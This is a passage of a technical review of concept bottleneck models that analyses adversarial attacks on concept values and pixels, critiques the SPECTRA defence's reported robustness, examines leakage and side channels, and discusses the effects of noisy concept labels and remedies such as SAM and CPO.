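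But a concept value can't be −0.11 if the concept predictor only outputs numbers between 0 and 1. The attacker can lower the joint space only to 0, which removes 0.3 from the score. The smallest change to the two spurs that removes the other 0.9 lowers each by 0.225. The values become (0.675, 0.575, 0) and the score is exactly 2.5, which no longer exceeds the threshold. The length of this change is √(0.225² + 0.225² + 0.1²), or about 0.33. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) notes that limits on the permitted range turn the formula into a simple convex optimisation problem, a type that computers solve reliably.

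The formula guarantees that no change shorter than 0.29 can alter this answer. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) explains that a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the change needed, since a better attack might need less. The guarantee covers only the class predictor, and only when the concepts are soft. A model with hard concepts would round the new values back to (1, 1, 0) and keep its answer.

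### A defence that lengthens the distance

Sridhar applied the formula to a 15-species bird model with soft concepts and a linear class predictor, and reported a smallest change of 0.46 for the undefended model. An attacker could make a change of that size by moving one concept by 0.46 or all 312 concepts by 0.026 each. Margins this small are plausible when a model has to tell similar birds apart.

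The other half is a defence called SPECTRA, which adds a third term to the usual joint training loss:

loss = concept loss + answer loss + λ × stability loss

stability loss = −log(1 + d²)

Here d is the smallest change that would alter the answer, and λ sets the strength of the new term. A larger d lowers the loss, so training favours models whose answers take a larger change to alter. The idea is reasonable because if a class predictor spreads its weight over many concepts, for example, an attacker has to move many of them.

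Sridhar reports that with SPECTRA, the smallest concept change that alters the answer rose from 0.46 to over 4,200, and accuracy stayed within 2.2% of the undefended model's. The reported settings show that these two results come from different models.

| Strength of the stability term (λ) | Species named correctly | Reported smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
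| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 0.300 | 54.9% | 49,129,937 |

The model with a reported smallest change of 14.30 lost about two points of accuracy, and the model with a value above 4,200 lost more than ten. Accuracy rose by five points at λ = 0.004, where the new term was almost too weak to matter, so differences of a few points, including the two-point loss, may just be noise.

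### Could any change be 4,200 long?

The 312 concept values all lie between 0 and 1, so the longest possible change, which switches every concept from 0 to 1 or back, has a length of √312, or about 17.7. A required change of 4,200 is more than 200 times that length.

Changing the concepts can still produce a wrong answer despite the defence. If even one correctly named bird needed a change longer than 17.7, no possible list of concepts could change its answer, so the model would name that species for every photograph and be right about one time in 15. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) describes this trivial case, in which a linear classifier's constant term is so large compared with its weights that every input gets the same label. Sridhar's model was right 61.6% of the time, so its answers do change within the permitted range.

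The figure of 14.30 is below the ceiling but probably still too high. Its square is 204, so a typical bird would need the equivalent of 204 fully reversed concepts. The smallest change for any bird can't be longer than its distance to the nearest bird that gets a different answer. With 15 species, an attribute separates the most pairs when seven species have it and eight lack it, which separates 56 of the 105 pairs. Even if all 312 attributes were split that way, the average pair of species would differ in only 166 of them, a distance of 12.9. Real birds would be much closer together, since most of them lack mostly the same attributes.

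The formula that Sridhar uses offers a likely explanation. It adds a small constant ε to the margin, so that the rival answer wins outright instead of tying:

d = (m + ε) / ‖w‖

If ε is 0.01 in the toy knee model, d is 1.21 / 4.12, which is still 0.29. Dividing all the weights and the threshold by a million changes no knee's answer, and the real smallest change is still 0.29 because the margin and the weights shrink together. But ε stays at 0.01, so the formula now gives 0.0100012 / 0.00000412, or about 2,400. The reported distance has grown more than eight-thousandfold, though the model is as easy to fool as before.

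The stability loss rewards this kind of shrinking. The answer loss opposes it, because a model with tiny weights is never confident in the right answer, but a strong enough stability term will outweigh the answer loss. A sudden collapse of the weights would also explain why the reported distance jumps from 1.97 to 14.30 between λ = 0.079 and λ = 0.083, which Sridhar interprets as a phase transition from a vulnerable model to a robust one. The collapse is an inference, because the paper gives neither the size of the weights nor the value of ε in this formula. Recomputing the distances with ε set to zero would test it.

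### From concept values to pixels

Most attackers can change the picture but not the concept values directly, so the defence matters only if it also makes pixel attacks harder. Sridhar argues that it does, and gives a correct one-line proof of part of the argument. If the concept predictor can stretch a change by at most a factor of L, then a concept change of length d requires a pixel change of length at least d/L.

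But Sridhar never measures L, and without it the bound could be almost worthless. Changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 colour image, a common size for these networks, by the common limit of 8/255 produces a change of length about 12.2. Even if the 14.30 were real, the bound would rule out this attack only if L were below 1.2. L is almost certainly much larger in an ordinary image network, since adversarial perturbations work because small pixel changes can change the output a lot.

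Sridhar then states, without proof, a stronger theorem that a longer concept change always needs a longer pixel change than a shorter one does, by at least the difference in their lengths divided by L. This is false in general. Suppose a model has two pixels and two concepts. The first concept moves as far as the first pixel, and the second concept moves a tenth as far as the second pixel, so L is 1. Moving the first concept by 0.2 takes a pixel change of only 0.2, while the shorter move of 0.05 in the second concept takes a pixel change of 0.5.

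The stability loss also doesn't directly protect the concept predictor, which Sinha and colleagues manipulated by changing the input pixels. Sridhar computes the loss from the recorded concept labels and the class predictor's weights, so it trains only the class predictor.

The paper's evidence from pixel attacks is two altered photographs, one with a computed perturbation on the tail of a black-footed albatross and the other with noise on the breast of a sooty albatross. The undefended model changed its answer both times, and the defended model kept its answer both times. Sridhar gives no success rate for pixel attacks over a set of images, so how well SPECTRA resists them is unknown.

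### Counting wrong concepts instead

Distance can also mean the number of concepts that must be wrong before the answer changes. This count is harder to inflate because rescaling the weights doesn't affect it. Chen and Zhao (2025) build a defence on it in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*. Their model replaces the linear class predictor with a probabilistic circuit, which computes how likely each answer is for any combination of attributes.

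The defense starts from the smallest number of attributes that separates any two classes, d. If d is 5, a list with two wrong attributes is still closer to the right class than to any other, so the model can tolerate two errors. In general, it can tolerate (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down. The defended model treats every combination within that distance of a class as evidence for that class. For example, a no-entry sign is red and round with a slash, so if an attack makes the model read "blue" instead of "red", the combination is still only one attribute away from "no entry".

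In one test, the model had to add up five handwritten digits while an attacker targeted one digit at a time with a pixel budget of 0.11. The defended model kept more than 80% of its answers correct, while the same model without the defence fell below 40%. But Chen and Zhao chose which combinations of digits could appear, so that any two classes differed in at least five places. Most real tasks don't have classes spaced this way. In the toy knee model, when there is no narrowing, two spurs count as "severe" and one does not, so the separation is 1 and the model can't tolerate any errors.

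Errors also spread from one attribute to another. In a set of traffic signs where every diamond was white, an attack on a single attribute sharply reduced accuracy on the others, possibly because the network had learned to infer colour from shape. Chen and Zhao reduced this effect with adversarial training.

Zhang and colleagues flip concepts at random in generated pictures, take the model's most frequent answer, and calculate how many deliberate flips are guaranteed not to change it. On a task with ten easily distinguished classes, the guarantee reached about three flips. On birds, it averaged less than 0.01 flips, so almost no picture was guaranteed to withstand even one. The ordinary network and the CBM had nearly the same guarantees on both tasks.

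### Compared with a network that has no bottleneck

Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether the bottleneck itself makes answers harder to change. They gave a sequential CBM, a joint CBM and an ordinary network the same layers and trained only the two CBMs with concept labels. They attacked all three with projected gradient descent, which adjusts the pixels in many small steps while keeping each pixel within a fixed distance of its original value.

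On birds, the ordinary network was more accurate without an attack and at attack limits of 0.0005 to 0.001. The sequential CBM took the lead at higher limits, and at 0.005 it was ahead of the ordinary network by 10.7 points and the joint CBM by 9. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.005 is only about a sixth of the common limit of 8/255. On digits, the sequential CBM led the ordinary network by 3.7 points under stronger attacks.

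The order reversed when Rasheed and colleagues retrained all the models with adversarial training. The ordinary bird network now beat the CBMs by about 9 points and was more robust to attack strengths not used in training. It also did best on birds against two other attacks. One of these, DeepFool, applies the margin formula repeatedly, treating the network as linear at each step. The results on digits were mixed.

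Rasheed and colleagues give too little weight to the reversal when they conclude that CBMs are inherently more robust. Anyone who expects an attack would probably use adversarial training, and the ordinary network would then be the better choice for birds. The evidence for the sequential CBM's lead without adversarial training also comes from only one attack method, because the researchers used the other two only on the retrained models.

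Their theoretical argument is also inconclusive. They reason that concepts filter out irrelevant details, so the answer should react less to small pixel changes. But they assume this rather than derive it, and Sinha and colleagues showed that a concept predictor can react strongly to tiny changes.

In 2026 Zhang and colleagues attacked a post-hoc CBM and an ordinary classifier, both built on ResNet-50, by changing the inputs to their image generator instead of the pixels. One attack altered the generator's latent code, the unnamed numbers it turns into a picture, and the other altered its concept values. The table gives the share of answers on birds that did not change.

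| What the attacker altered | Attack size | Ordinary network | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% |
| Concept values | 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% |
| Concept values | 0.03 | 44% | 41% |

The CBM resisted the first attack better and the second one worse. The last row shows hardly any difference. Its percentages come in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 pictures, so a gap of three points would be six pictures. A lower score in the concept rows is not clearly a fault, because the attack changes the bird's attributes, and a model that relies on attributes should change its answer at some point.

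Random changes to the generated birds flipped the CBM's answers slightly more often than the ordinary network's at all nine strengths tested, but only one of the nine differences was statistically significant after correction for repeated testing. The comparison also depended on the underlying network. When Zhang and colleagues added classes that resembled the existing ones to the ten-class task, changes to the latent code generally flipped the CBM's answers less often than the ordinary network's when both were built on ResNet-50. With DenseNet-161, the largest latent change flipped 11.5% of the CBM's answers and 8.5% of the ordinary network's.

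## Can the answer change while the displayed concepts stay the same?

If the class predictor receives only the rounded concepts, the answer can't change while the displayed concepts stay the same. Few CBMs meet that condition. Most pass on the unrounded values, and many add a path that bypasses the concepts, because both tend to make the answers more accurate. Either one lets an attacker change the answer without changing the displayed concepts. Researchers at the University of Oslo did this with 57% of the bird photographs they attacked, though their model had learned its concepts badly, which probably made it easy to attack.

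### What rounding guarantees

With hard concepts, an attacker can't change the answer without changing the display. The user sees h(g(x)), where h is the rounding step, and the answer is f(h(g(x))). Two images with the same display therefore give f the same input, and f returns the same answer.

If the display shows every concept value that the class predictor receives, the answer can't change while the displayed concepts stay the same, no matter how badly the concept predictor works or how much the attacker knows. But if a program passes 112 rounded concepts to the class predictor and shows the user only ten of them, the attacker can manipulate the other 102 to change the answer.

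Rounding doesn't make the answer harder to change. A hard version of the toy knee model rounds (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) to (1, 1, 0), which scores 4, so the answer is "severe". If an attacker lowers the tibia spur from 0.8 to just under 0.5, the rounded input becomes (1, 0, 0), which scores 2 and changes the answer. That takes a change of about 0.3, slightly less than the 0.33 that the soft version requires. But the display now shows "yes, no, no", so a radiologist who checks the X-ray for a tibia spur can find the fault.

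### Two knees with the same description

In the soft version, the answer can change without the radiologist seeing any change in the displayed concepts. The values (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) score 3.7, which is "severe". The smallest change that lowers the score to the threshold of 2.5 gives (0.675, 0.575, 0). Just below that point, at (0.67, 0.57, 0), the score is 1.34 + 1.14 = 2.48, and the answer is no longer "severe". The radiologist sees "yes, yes, no" for both knees.

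In the toy model, five of the eight possible displays fit either answer. For example, "yes, yes, no" covers every score from 2 to almost 5.5. The other three displays show a narrowed joint space and at least one spur, and they always mean "severe" (apart from an exact tie at 2.5). The answer can also differ without an attacker. The two sets of values could belong to two patients, whose doctors would receive identical reasons and different grades.

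The decimals in this example reflect only the concept predictor's confidence. The weights 2, 2 and 3 could have come from independent training on true concept labels, in which case the class predictor could not have learned hidden uses for the decimals. So a CBM without leakage can still change its answer while the displayed concepts stay the same. Leakage makes the problem worse because the decimals then also carry information unrelated to the concept's name.

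### Decimals that carry more than the concept

Two groups demonstrated leakage in 2021. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used images of handwritten digits with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image. A second network had to predict from the two concept probabilities whether each digit was odd or even. Half the digits were odd, so the true concept labels would have allowed only 50% accuracy, but the network reached 69%.

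A concept probability reflects how far a picture lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 might get a probability of 0.02 and a 0 something much smaller. Both appear as "no", but the difference helps to tell the digits apart. Mahinpei and colleagues trained the concept predictor before introducing the odd-or-even task, so it wasn't optimized to pass on this information. Sequential training therefore doesn't prevent leakage.

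In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the concept list was incomplete. The right answer was "yes" when at least two of three independent yes-or-no facts held, but the model had concepts for only two of them. The third fact decides the answer only when the other two disagree. The researchers scored models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. True labels for the two facts give no basis for ranking a "yes" case above a "no" case only if the facts disagree in both, which happens in a quarter of such pairs. Guessing gets half of those right, so the best possible AUC is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. A network trained on the true labels reached that score. The jointly trained CBM scored 0.999, so its two concept values must also have carried information about the third fact.

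Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same thing on the knee X-rays. They trained CBMs with only one of the ten concepts and compared them with a model that received the radiologists' true value for that concept. The table gives the typical error in the severity grade for the tenth concept and for all ten together.

| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
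|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent CBM | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained model did almost as well with one concept as with ten, and far better than the true value of that concept would allow. Its single number was labeled as a knee feature but encoded overall severity. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only method that achieves the goals of CBMs. Independent training removes the incentive to hide information, but the model still receives decimals in use, so the problem of the two knees remains.

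### Measuring the leak

Later work measured the effect shown in these demonstrations. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the answer that soft concepts hold and hard concepts lack. This is close to the question here, because it is the information the decimals add once the displayed concepts are known.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure for each concept, called concept-task leakage (CTL), which compares the predicted concept with the true one:

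CTL = max(0, (I(predicted concept; answer) − I(true concept; answer)) / H(answer))

I is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity provides about another, and H is the uncertainty about the answer, also in bits. In the task with three facts, the answer is a fair coin toss, so H is 1 bit. The true value of a single fact predicts the answer 75% of the time, which amounts to about 0.19 bits. If the predicted value of that concept completely determined the answer, its CTL would be 1 − 0.19 = 0.81. Inter-concept leakage similarly measures how much two predicted concepts reveal about each other beyond what the true ones do. A hard CBM that gets every concept right scores zero on both measures, because its predicted values are identical to the true ones.

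*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both measures to four designs, with one training run each. The plain CBM had a CTL of 0.05, concept embedding models had 0.10, and probabilistic CBMs, which treat each concept as a distribution, had 0.11. The energy-based CBM scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image, so its concepts don't have to carry anything extra. A model can therefore get a perfect leakage score by ignoring its concepts, even though the concepts it displays are then no guide to its answer.

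*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor with access to the true concepts. By this measure, the joint knee model above leaks heavily. The paper proposes fixing in advance which concepts may influence each other and which may influence the answer. This prevents some illegitimate uses of a concept, but the leakage measure explicitly exempts models with side channels, which can legitimately exceed the best predictor's accuracy.

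### An attack that keeps every displayed concept

*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* presents an attack that exploits the difference between what the user reads and what the class predictor receives. Tobias Opsahl and Vegard Antun designed it to produce an image that looks the same and has the same displayed concepts but gets a different answer. They modified projected gradient descent, the standard attack that Rasheed and colleagues also used, to hold back pixel changes that would push concepts near the 0.5 cut-off across it. If any displayed concept still changes, the attempt counts as a failure.

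They ran their attack on every test image that the model had classified correctly and compared it with the standard attack, which does not try to keep the concepts unchanged. Both columns count only the images for which the model's answer changed while every displayed concept stayed the same.

| Dataset | Concept-preserving attack | Standard attack |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB), 112 concepts | 57.4% | 16.2% |
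| ConceptShapes, 10 classes, 5 concepts | 35.5% | 31.4% |
| ConceptShapes, 21 classes, 9 concepts | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The paper's title is misleading on one point, because Opsahl and Antun did not attack the hybrid models it describes. All these rates come from a plain CBM with soft concepts, so they show how the attack varies between datasets but not between types of model.

The bird figure is the most striking, but it is the least reliable guide to how a good CBM would behave. About half of the test images had 15 or more wrong concepts out of 112. Opsahl and Antun describe this as about as good as random guessing, since most concepts are absent from most birds. The bird models of Koh and colleagues got three or four wrong on average. A model whose yes-or-no concepts barely describe the bird can hardly be naming the species from them, so it must rely heavily on the decimals. This gives an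 attacker many ways to change the answer without changing the displayed concepts. A test on a bird model with accurate concepts could well give a lower rate.

The model did learn its concepts on ConceptShapes, a set of artificial pictures that Opsahl and Antun made for the purpose. Each picture contains two shapes, and the class is the pair, such as "triangle and rectangle". The concepts are properties like size, colour and stripes, not shapes. They help only because each class has its own typical combination, in which every concept appears as expected 98% of the time. A model that relies on the shapes themselves therefore has to pass that information through concepts called "thick outline" and "striped". This may be why the standard attack did nearly as well as the special one. An attack aimed only at changing the answer will often leave the displayed concepts unchanged.

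The size of the alterations is less of a problem here than it was for Sinha and colleagues. On the bird photographs, the reported settings limit the change at any pixel to about 6 brightness steps out of 255, within the common limit of 8. On the artificial shapes, the settings allow much larger changes, and Opsahl and Antun did not ask anyone whether the altered pictures looked the same. They also describe their algorithm as a demonstration with many possible improvements, so a better attack may succeed on images where theirs failed.

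When the attack succeeds, the displayed concepts cannot explain why the answer changed, because they are the same before and after. The explanation is therefore unfaithful even if every concept is correct. Comparing the display with the photograph is the natural check against a falsified list, but here a user would find the bird correctly described and only its name wrong. A table of species and their concepts would expose the mismatch for birds, as it would with falsified lists, but no such table exists for knees.

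### Paths around the concepts

Rounding would stop this attack on a plain CBM, but it does nothing about a side channel. The simplest side channel is a hybrid CBM, which adds units with no names to the bottleneck. Suppose the hard knee model gains one unnamed unit u, with a value between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the X-ray:

score = 2a + 2b + 3c + 2u

A knee with a femur spur and nothing else now scores 2 + 2u. The model rates it "severe" only when u is above 0.25, but the display reads "yes, no, no" either way. An attacker can therefore change the rating by changing u alone.

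Sinha and Zhang list extra unnamed concepts and side channels among the published remedies for leakage. These are meant to keep the missing information out of the named concepts by giving the model another place to encode it, but they don't work reliably. When Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed unit to their model with two of the three facts, the unit did not consistently learn the missing fact, and sometimes it picked up information about the named ones. Even when the remedy works, it only moves the information out of a misleadingly named concept and into an unnamed unit.

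The hybrid models of Opsahl and Antun connect an earlier layer directly to the output, bypassing the concepts. They classified birds more accurately than a plain CBM, but they may have little need for their concepts. Rounding the concepts to 0 or 1 substantially lowered the plain CBM's accuracy on birds but hardly changed the hybrids'. On artificial pictures whose concepts had no relation to the class, the hybrids did as well as an ordinary network, so they had learned to ignore the concepts, even though the displayed concepts would have looked just as informative. The published version, *Hybrid Concept-based Models* (Opsahl, 2026), claims only that hybrids "can" outperform other models, and still concludes that attacks that change the answer but not the displayed concepts cast doubt on the interpretability of concept-based models.

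Concept embedding models have a less obvious side channel. The user sees a probability for each concept, but the class predictor receives a vector, a list of numbers that the network computes from each image. Even when a user sets a concept to "yes", the model uses a "present" vector that depends on the image. Two X-rays that both show a 100% probability of a femur spur can therefore produce different vectors. Rounding the probability doesn't help because the extra information is in the vector.

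Language models with a concept bottleneck need a side channel more than image models do, because no list of concepts covers everything that goes into a sentence, such as grammar or people's names. Some designs therefore add an unsupervised layer, whose units have no names, beside the concept layer and use both layers to choose each word. This can defeat intervention, since if a user turns off "angry tone" but the unsupervised layer also encodes anger, the text stays angry.

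Adversarial training in these models is meant to remove the named concepts from the unsupervised layer. A small classifier is trained to predict the concepts from that layer, while training adjusts the layer until the classifier does no better than chance. ("Adversarial" here refers to this contest, not to altered inputs.) If the training succeeds, the named concepts affect the text only through the concept layer, so the user's corrections take effect. All other information still passes through the unsupervised layer, so the same displayed concepts can accompany very different texts.

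A classifier's failure to find a concept also doesn't prove that the concept is gone. Mahinpei and colleagues saw a similar failure in image models trained to keep their concept dimensions uncorrelated. The researchers could still predict each of three concepts from any of the dimensions, because uncorrelated quantities can depend on each other in nonlinear ways.

### Is some leakage worth having?

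Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model that uses only the listed concepts lacks any information the list leaves out. He calls leakage benign if the extra information covers whatever the named concepts lack about the answer, and if the information about each named concept is in the part of the model that an intervention replaces.

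To encourage this, he adds a training penalty for wrong answers when all the concepts are set to their true values. He tested it on bird classification with only 22 concepts, using a hybrid CBM with 500 unnamed units. The hybrid classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, against 47.6% for an independent CBM, and its concept predictions were about as accurate as the independent CBM's. Correcting its concepts improved its answers, which doesn't happen with large hybrids trained in the usual way.

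He also compared the five bottleneck units with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid and the independent CBM shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two independent CBMs share when they start from different random settings. Without the penalty, the average was 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as evidence that the hybrid uses concepts much as the independent model does.

The evidence on corrections is good, but the argument from the largest weights is weaker, because many small weights can together have more effect than a few large ones. If the units range from 0 to 1, 500 of them with a weight of 0.02 each can move a score by 10, as much as five concepts with a weight of 2 each. The hybrid's 26 extra points of accuracy most likely come from the unnamed units.

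Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions also suit an attacker. If a model keeps the named concepts separate from everything else, someone can change everything else without changing the named concepts. He accepts that safety concerns about leakage, such as models learning accidental associations, are legitimate, but leaves them unanswered on the grounds that they apply to neural networks in general. His experiments involve no attacker. He argues that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than one from an inaccurate model. That is convincing for a user who knows that the explanation is partial, but a yes-or-no list on its own does not show this.

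### The price of closing the paths

How much accuracy a strict bottleneck loses depends mostly on the concept list. With all 112 bird concepts, the independent CBM of Koh and colleagues was about four percentage points less accurate than the joint one. With 22 concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga's independent model fell 26 points behind the hybrid. On knee data, Margeloiu and colleagues found almost no loss with all ten concepts (a typical error of 0.44 instead of 0.42) and a very large loss with a single concept.

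These comparisons understate the accuracy lost under the full guarantee, because independent CBMs still pass decimal values to the class predictor. Rounding those values lowers accuracy further. Opsahl and Antun plot this loss on birds without giving a number, but they describe it as substantial. An incomplete concept list cannot be the cause, since a simple model given the true concept labels classified every bird correctly. The loss comes from errors in the predicted concepts. For example, a value of 0.45 for a red belly means the belly may well be red, but rounding turns it into a "no".

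Hard concepts therefore look most practical where the concept list is nearly complete and the concept predictor is accurate. The knee-grading list is nearly complete, since the ten true concept values predict the grade with a typical error of only 0.16, but the predicted concepts are still far less useful than the true ones. Where hard concepts would reduce accuracy too much, a designer can keep the side channel and display its share of the score. In the hybrid knee model, a user could read "femur spur: 2 points; unnamed evidence: 1.2 points; severe". An attack through u would then at least change the displayed unnamed share, although the user could not check whether that evidence was real.

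## What do accidental errors in the training labels do?

Wrong concept labels can make a CBM's answers or its displayed concepts much less accurate, and which is affected more depends largely on the training method. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped 40% of the bird concept labels at random. An independently trained model then named almost no species correctly but still got 85% of its concepts right. A jointly trained model named half the birds correctly, but only 57% of its concepts were right, not much better than tossing a coin.

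Unlike the attacks discussed so far, which alter an input or a concept value, wrong training labels change the model itself, even when the errors are accidental.

### Who writes the labels, and how they go wrong

Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, blame wrong labels on tired annotators, subjective judgements and the training process. Training programs routinely crop pictures at random to add variety, and if a crop cuts off a bird's tail, the label "striped tail" becomes wrong. They also cite a finding that 12% of the animal pictures in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection, are labeled as the wrong animal. They expect concept labels to be worse, since an annotator may have to assign a hundred of them to each picture.

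The majority vote within each bird species removes most scattered mistakes. A species has about 30 training photographs. If each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that more than half of the 30 are wrong is about one in 20,000. Even with a 40% chance of error, it is about one in ten. But the vote doesn't help when the mistakes share a cause. If most workers call a reddish-brown belly red, every photograph of that species will be labeled as having a red belly.

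Many newer CBMs get their labels from other models. Some, like the Label-free CBM, score pictures with CLIP. Others, described by Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, ask a vision-language model whether the concept is present. The concept lists that language models write for these designs can include entries that are irrelevant or impossible to see, so Debole and colleagues used expert-written lists to make the test fair when they compared three such designs on three datasets. The machine-made labels could still differ noticeably from human ones, and in many cases the CBM gave the right answer from poor concepts.

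A compromise is to have experts label a small part of the data. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) spread a few expert labels to other pictures that a vision-language model represents similarly. They report more accurate concepts than in CBMs trained only on machine labels, even when experts label just 1% of the data. But because each expert label also affects other pictures, a wrong one does more harm.

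Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT which of the 112 bird concepts each species has, and report that its labels matched the human ones only 21.8% of the time. This figure is unlikely to be a count of matching yes-or-no labels, because reversing every label would then give 78% agreement. It may measure the overlap among concepts marked as present. A CBM trained on ChatGPT's labels still identified 68.5% of the birds correctly, compared with 74.3% for one trained on human labels.

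This loss is probably small because ChatGPT labelled whole species. A wrong list of concepts still identifies a species if every bird of that species has the same list and no other species shares it. The class predictor can learn the wrong list as easily as the right one, so accurate answers are weak evidence that the labels are true.

### Flipping labels at random

For their main experiments, Park and colleagues flipped each concept label with a fixed probability between 10% and 40%. They used the bird dataset CUB and AwA2, a newer version of the animal dataset, with 37,322 photographs. They seem to have flipped the bird labels after the majority vote, so the vote would not have corrected these errors. The table shows the results on CUB for two training methods.

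| Labels flipped | Species right, independent | Concepts right, independent | Species right, joint | Concepts right, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.7% | 93.8% | 75.2% | 85.9% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 91.6% | 69.2% | 78.4% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 89.1% | 59.8% | 67.6% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 50.1% | 57.3% |

Without flipped labels, the independent model identified 74.3% of the birds and 96.5% of the concepts correctly. Flipping one label in ten lowered its species accuracy by almost 17 percentage points but its concept accuracy by fewer than three. Flipping only the concept labels lowered accuracy almost as much as corrupting both kinds of label, while changing only the species labels did much less harm.

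Joint training protects the answers because its answer loss uses the species labels, which are still correct. Wrong concept labels also encourage leakage. A model whose displayed concepts are right 57% of the time can't be using those concepts to identify half of all birds correctly from among 200 species.

The joint model's concept scores are just below 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, the shares of labels that the flips left correct. This could be because the network memorised the wrong labels and gave similar ones to new pictures, or because the researchers flipped the test labels too, in which case the concepts are better than they look. The results of Penaloza and colleagues suggest that the damage is real. They describe flipping only the training labels, and their jointly trained models also lost far more concept quality than answer accuracy.

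The animal dataset was easier. The independent model's accuracy fell from 86.5% with no labels flipped to 85.5% with 10% flipped and 77.1% with 30%, then dropped to 41.9% with 40%. The dataset has only 50 classes and 85 attributes, so more labels can be wrong before one animal's attribute list resembles another's. At the highest noise level, the jointly trained model still classified 81.7% of the animals correctly, though it got only 57.4% of the concepts right.

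Park and colleagues saw similar declines with two other image networks and four newer CBM designs, and also when they confined the errors to groups of related concepts, such as wing colours. Replacing the linear class predictor with a two-layer network made the class predictions slightly worse.

### A quarter of the concepts

The independent model got about 16 of the 112 concepts wrong at the highest noise level and four without noise. The extra errors were concentrated in a minority of concepts. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy fell by more than the average, and about 23% of concepts were susceptible. With 40% of labels flipped, the model predicted the susceptible concepts correctly only 39.6% of the time and the others 98.6% of the time.

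Susceptible concepts did worse than average by definition, but the definition doesn't guarantee a gap this wide, and similar concepts were susceptible each time the researchers repeated the experiment with new random flips. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights were all susceptible, which helps to explain why a modest loss of concept accuracy ruined the species predictions.

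Park and colleagues suspect that the susceptible concepts are more ambiguous. Ambiguity alone should push accuracy towards 50%, but accuracy on these concepts fell below that. A simpler explanation is that they are mostly concepts the bird has. If one bird in ten has a concept, only 42% of the labels for that concept are "yes" after 40% are flipped. A predictor that can no longer tell which birds have the concept will mostly predict "no", so it will be right about nearly every absent concept and wrong about most of the present ones.

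If so, "85% of concepts right" makes the list of concepts shown to the user seem more accurate than it is. The list would omit most of the bird's real features, but the score would stay high because the model correctly leaves out the features the bird lacks. Reporting accuracy separately for present and absent concepts would show whether this is happening.

### Training that relies less on each label

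Park and colleagues recommend sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a general training method. Ordinary training changes the network's weights in the direction that lowers the loss. SAM first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, calculates the change that would lower the loss from there, and applies that change to the original weights. This favours weights that keep the loss low even if they shift slightly. Memorising a wrong label tends to need finely tuned weights, so SAM should discourage it. Park and colleagues show that, for a simplified two-layer network, SAM acts like a penalty on large internal values and large final weights.

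On birds, SAM raised the independent model's species accuracy from 74.3% to 79.0% with no labels flipped, from 50.4% to 54.2% with 20% flipped, from 23.3% to 28.5% with 30% flipped, and from 4% to 5% with 40% flipped. The gain at 20% recovered about a sixth of the accuracy lost to the noise. Because the gain without flipped labels was nearly as large as the largest gain with them, SAM looks like a better way of training these models in general, with little special protection against wrong labels. It did improve the susceptible concepts by about four points at both noise levels, while the others hardly changed.

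Penaloza and colleagues replace the usual concept loss, cross-entropy, which assumes that the recorded label is correct. Their alternative, Concept Preference Optimization (CPO), assumes only that the recorded label is better than the model's own guess. It adapts a method for training language models on pairs of answers in which people preferred one answer to the other.

For each concept, CPO draws a guess at random, using the model's current probabilities. If the guess matches the recorded label, there is nothing to compare and the model doesn't change. If they differ, the model takes an ordinary cross-entropy step. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. Cross-entropy always pulls towards that label with strength 1 − p. CPO pulls with the same strength, but only when the guess differs, which happens with probability 1 − p. Its average pull is therefore

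(1 − p) × (1 − p) = (1 − p)²

| Probability the model gives the recorded label | Pull of cross-entropy | Average pull of CPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

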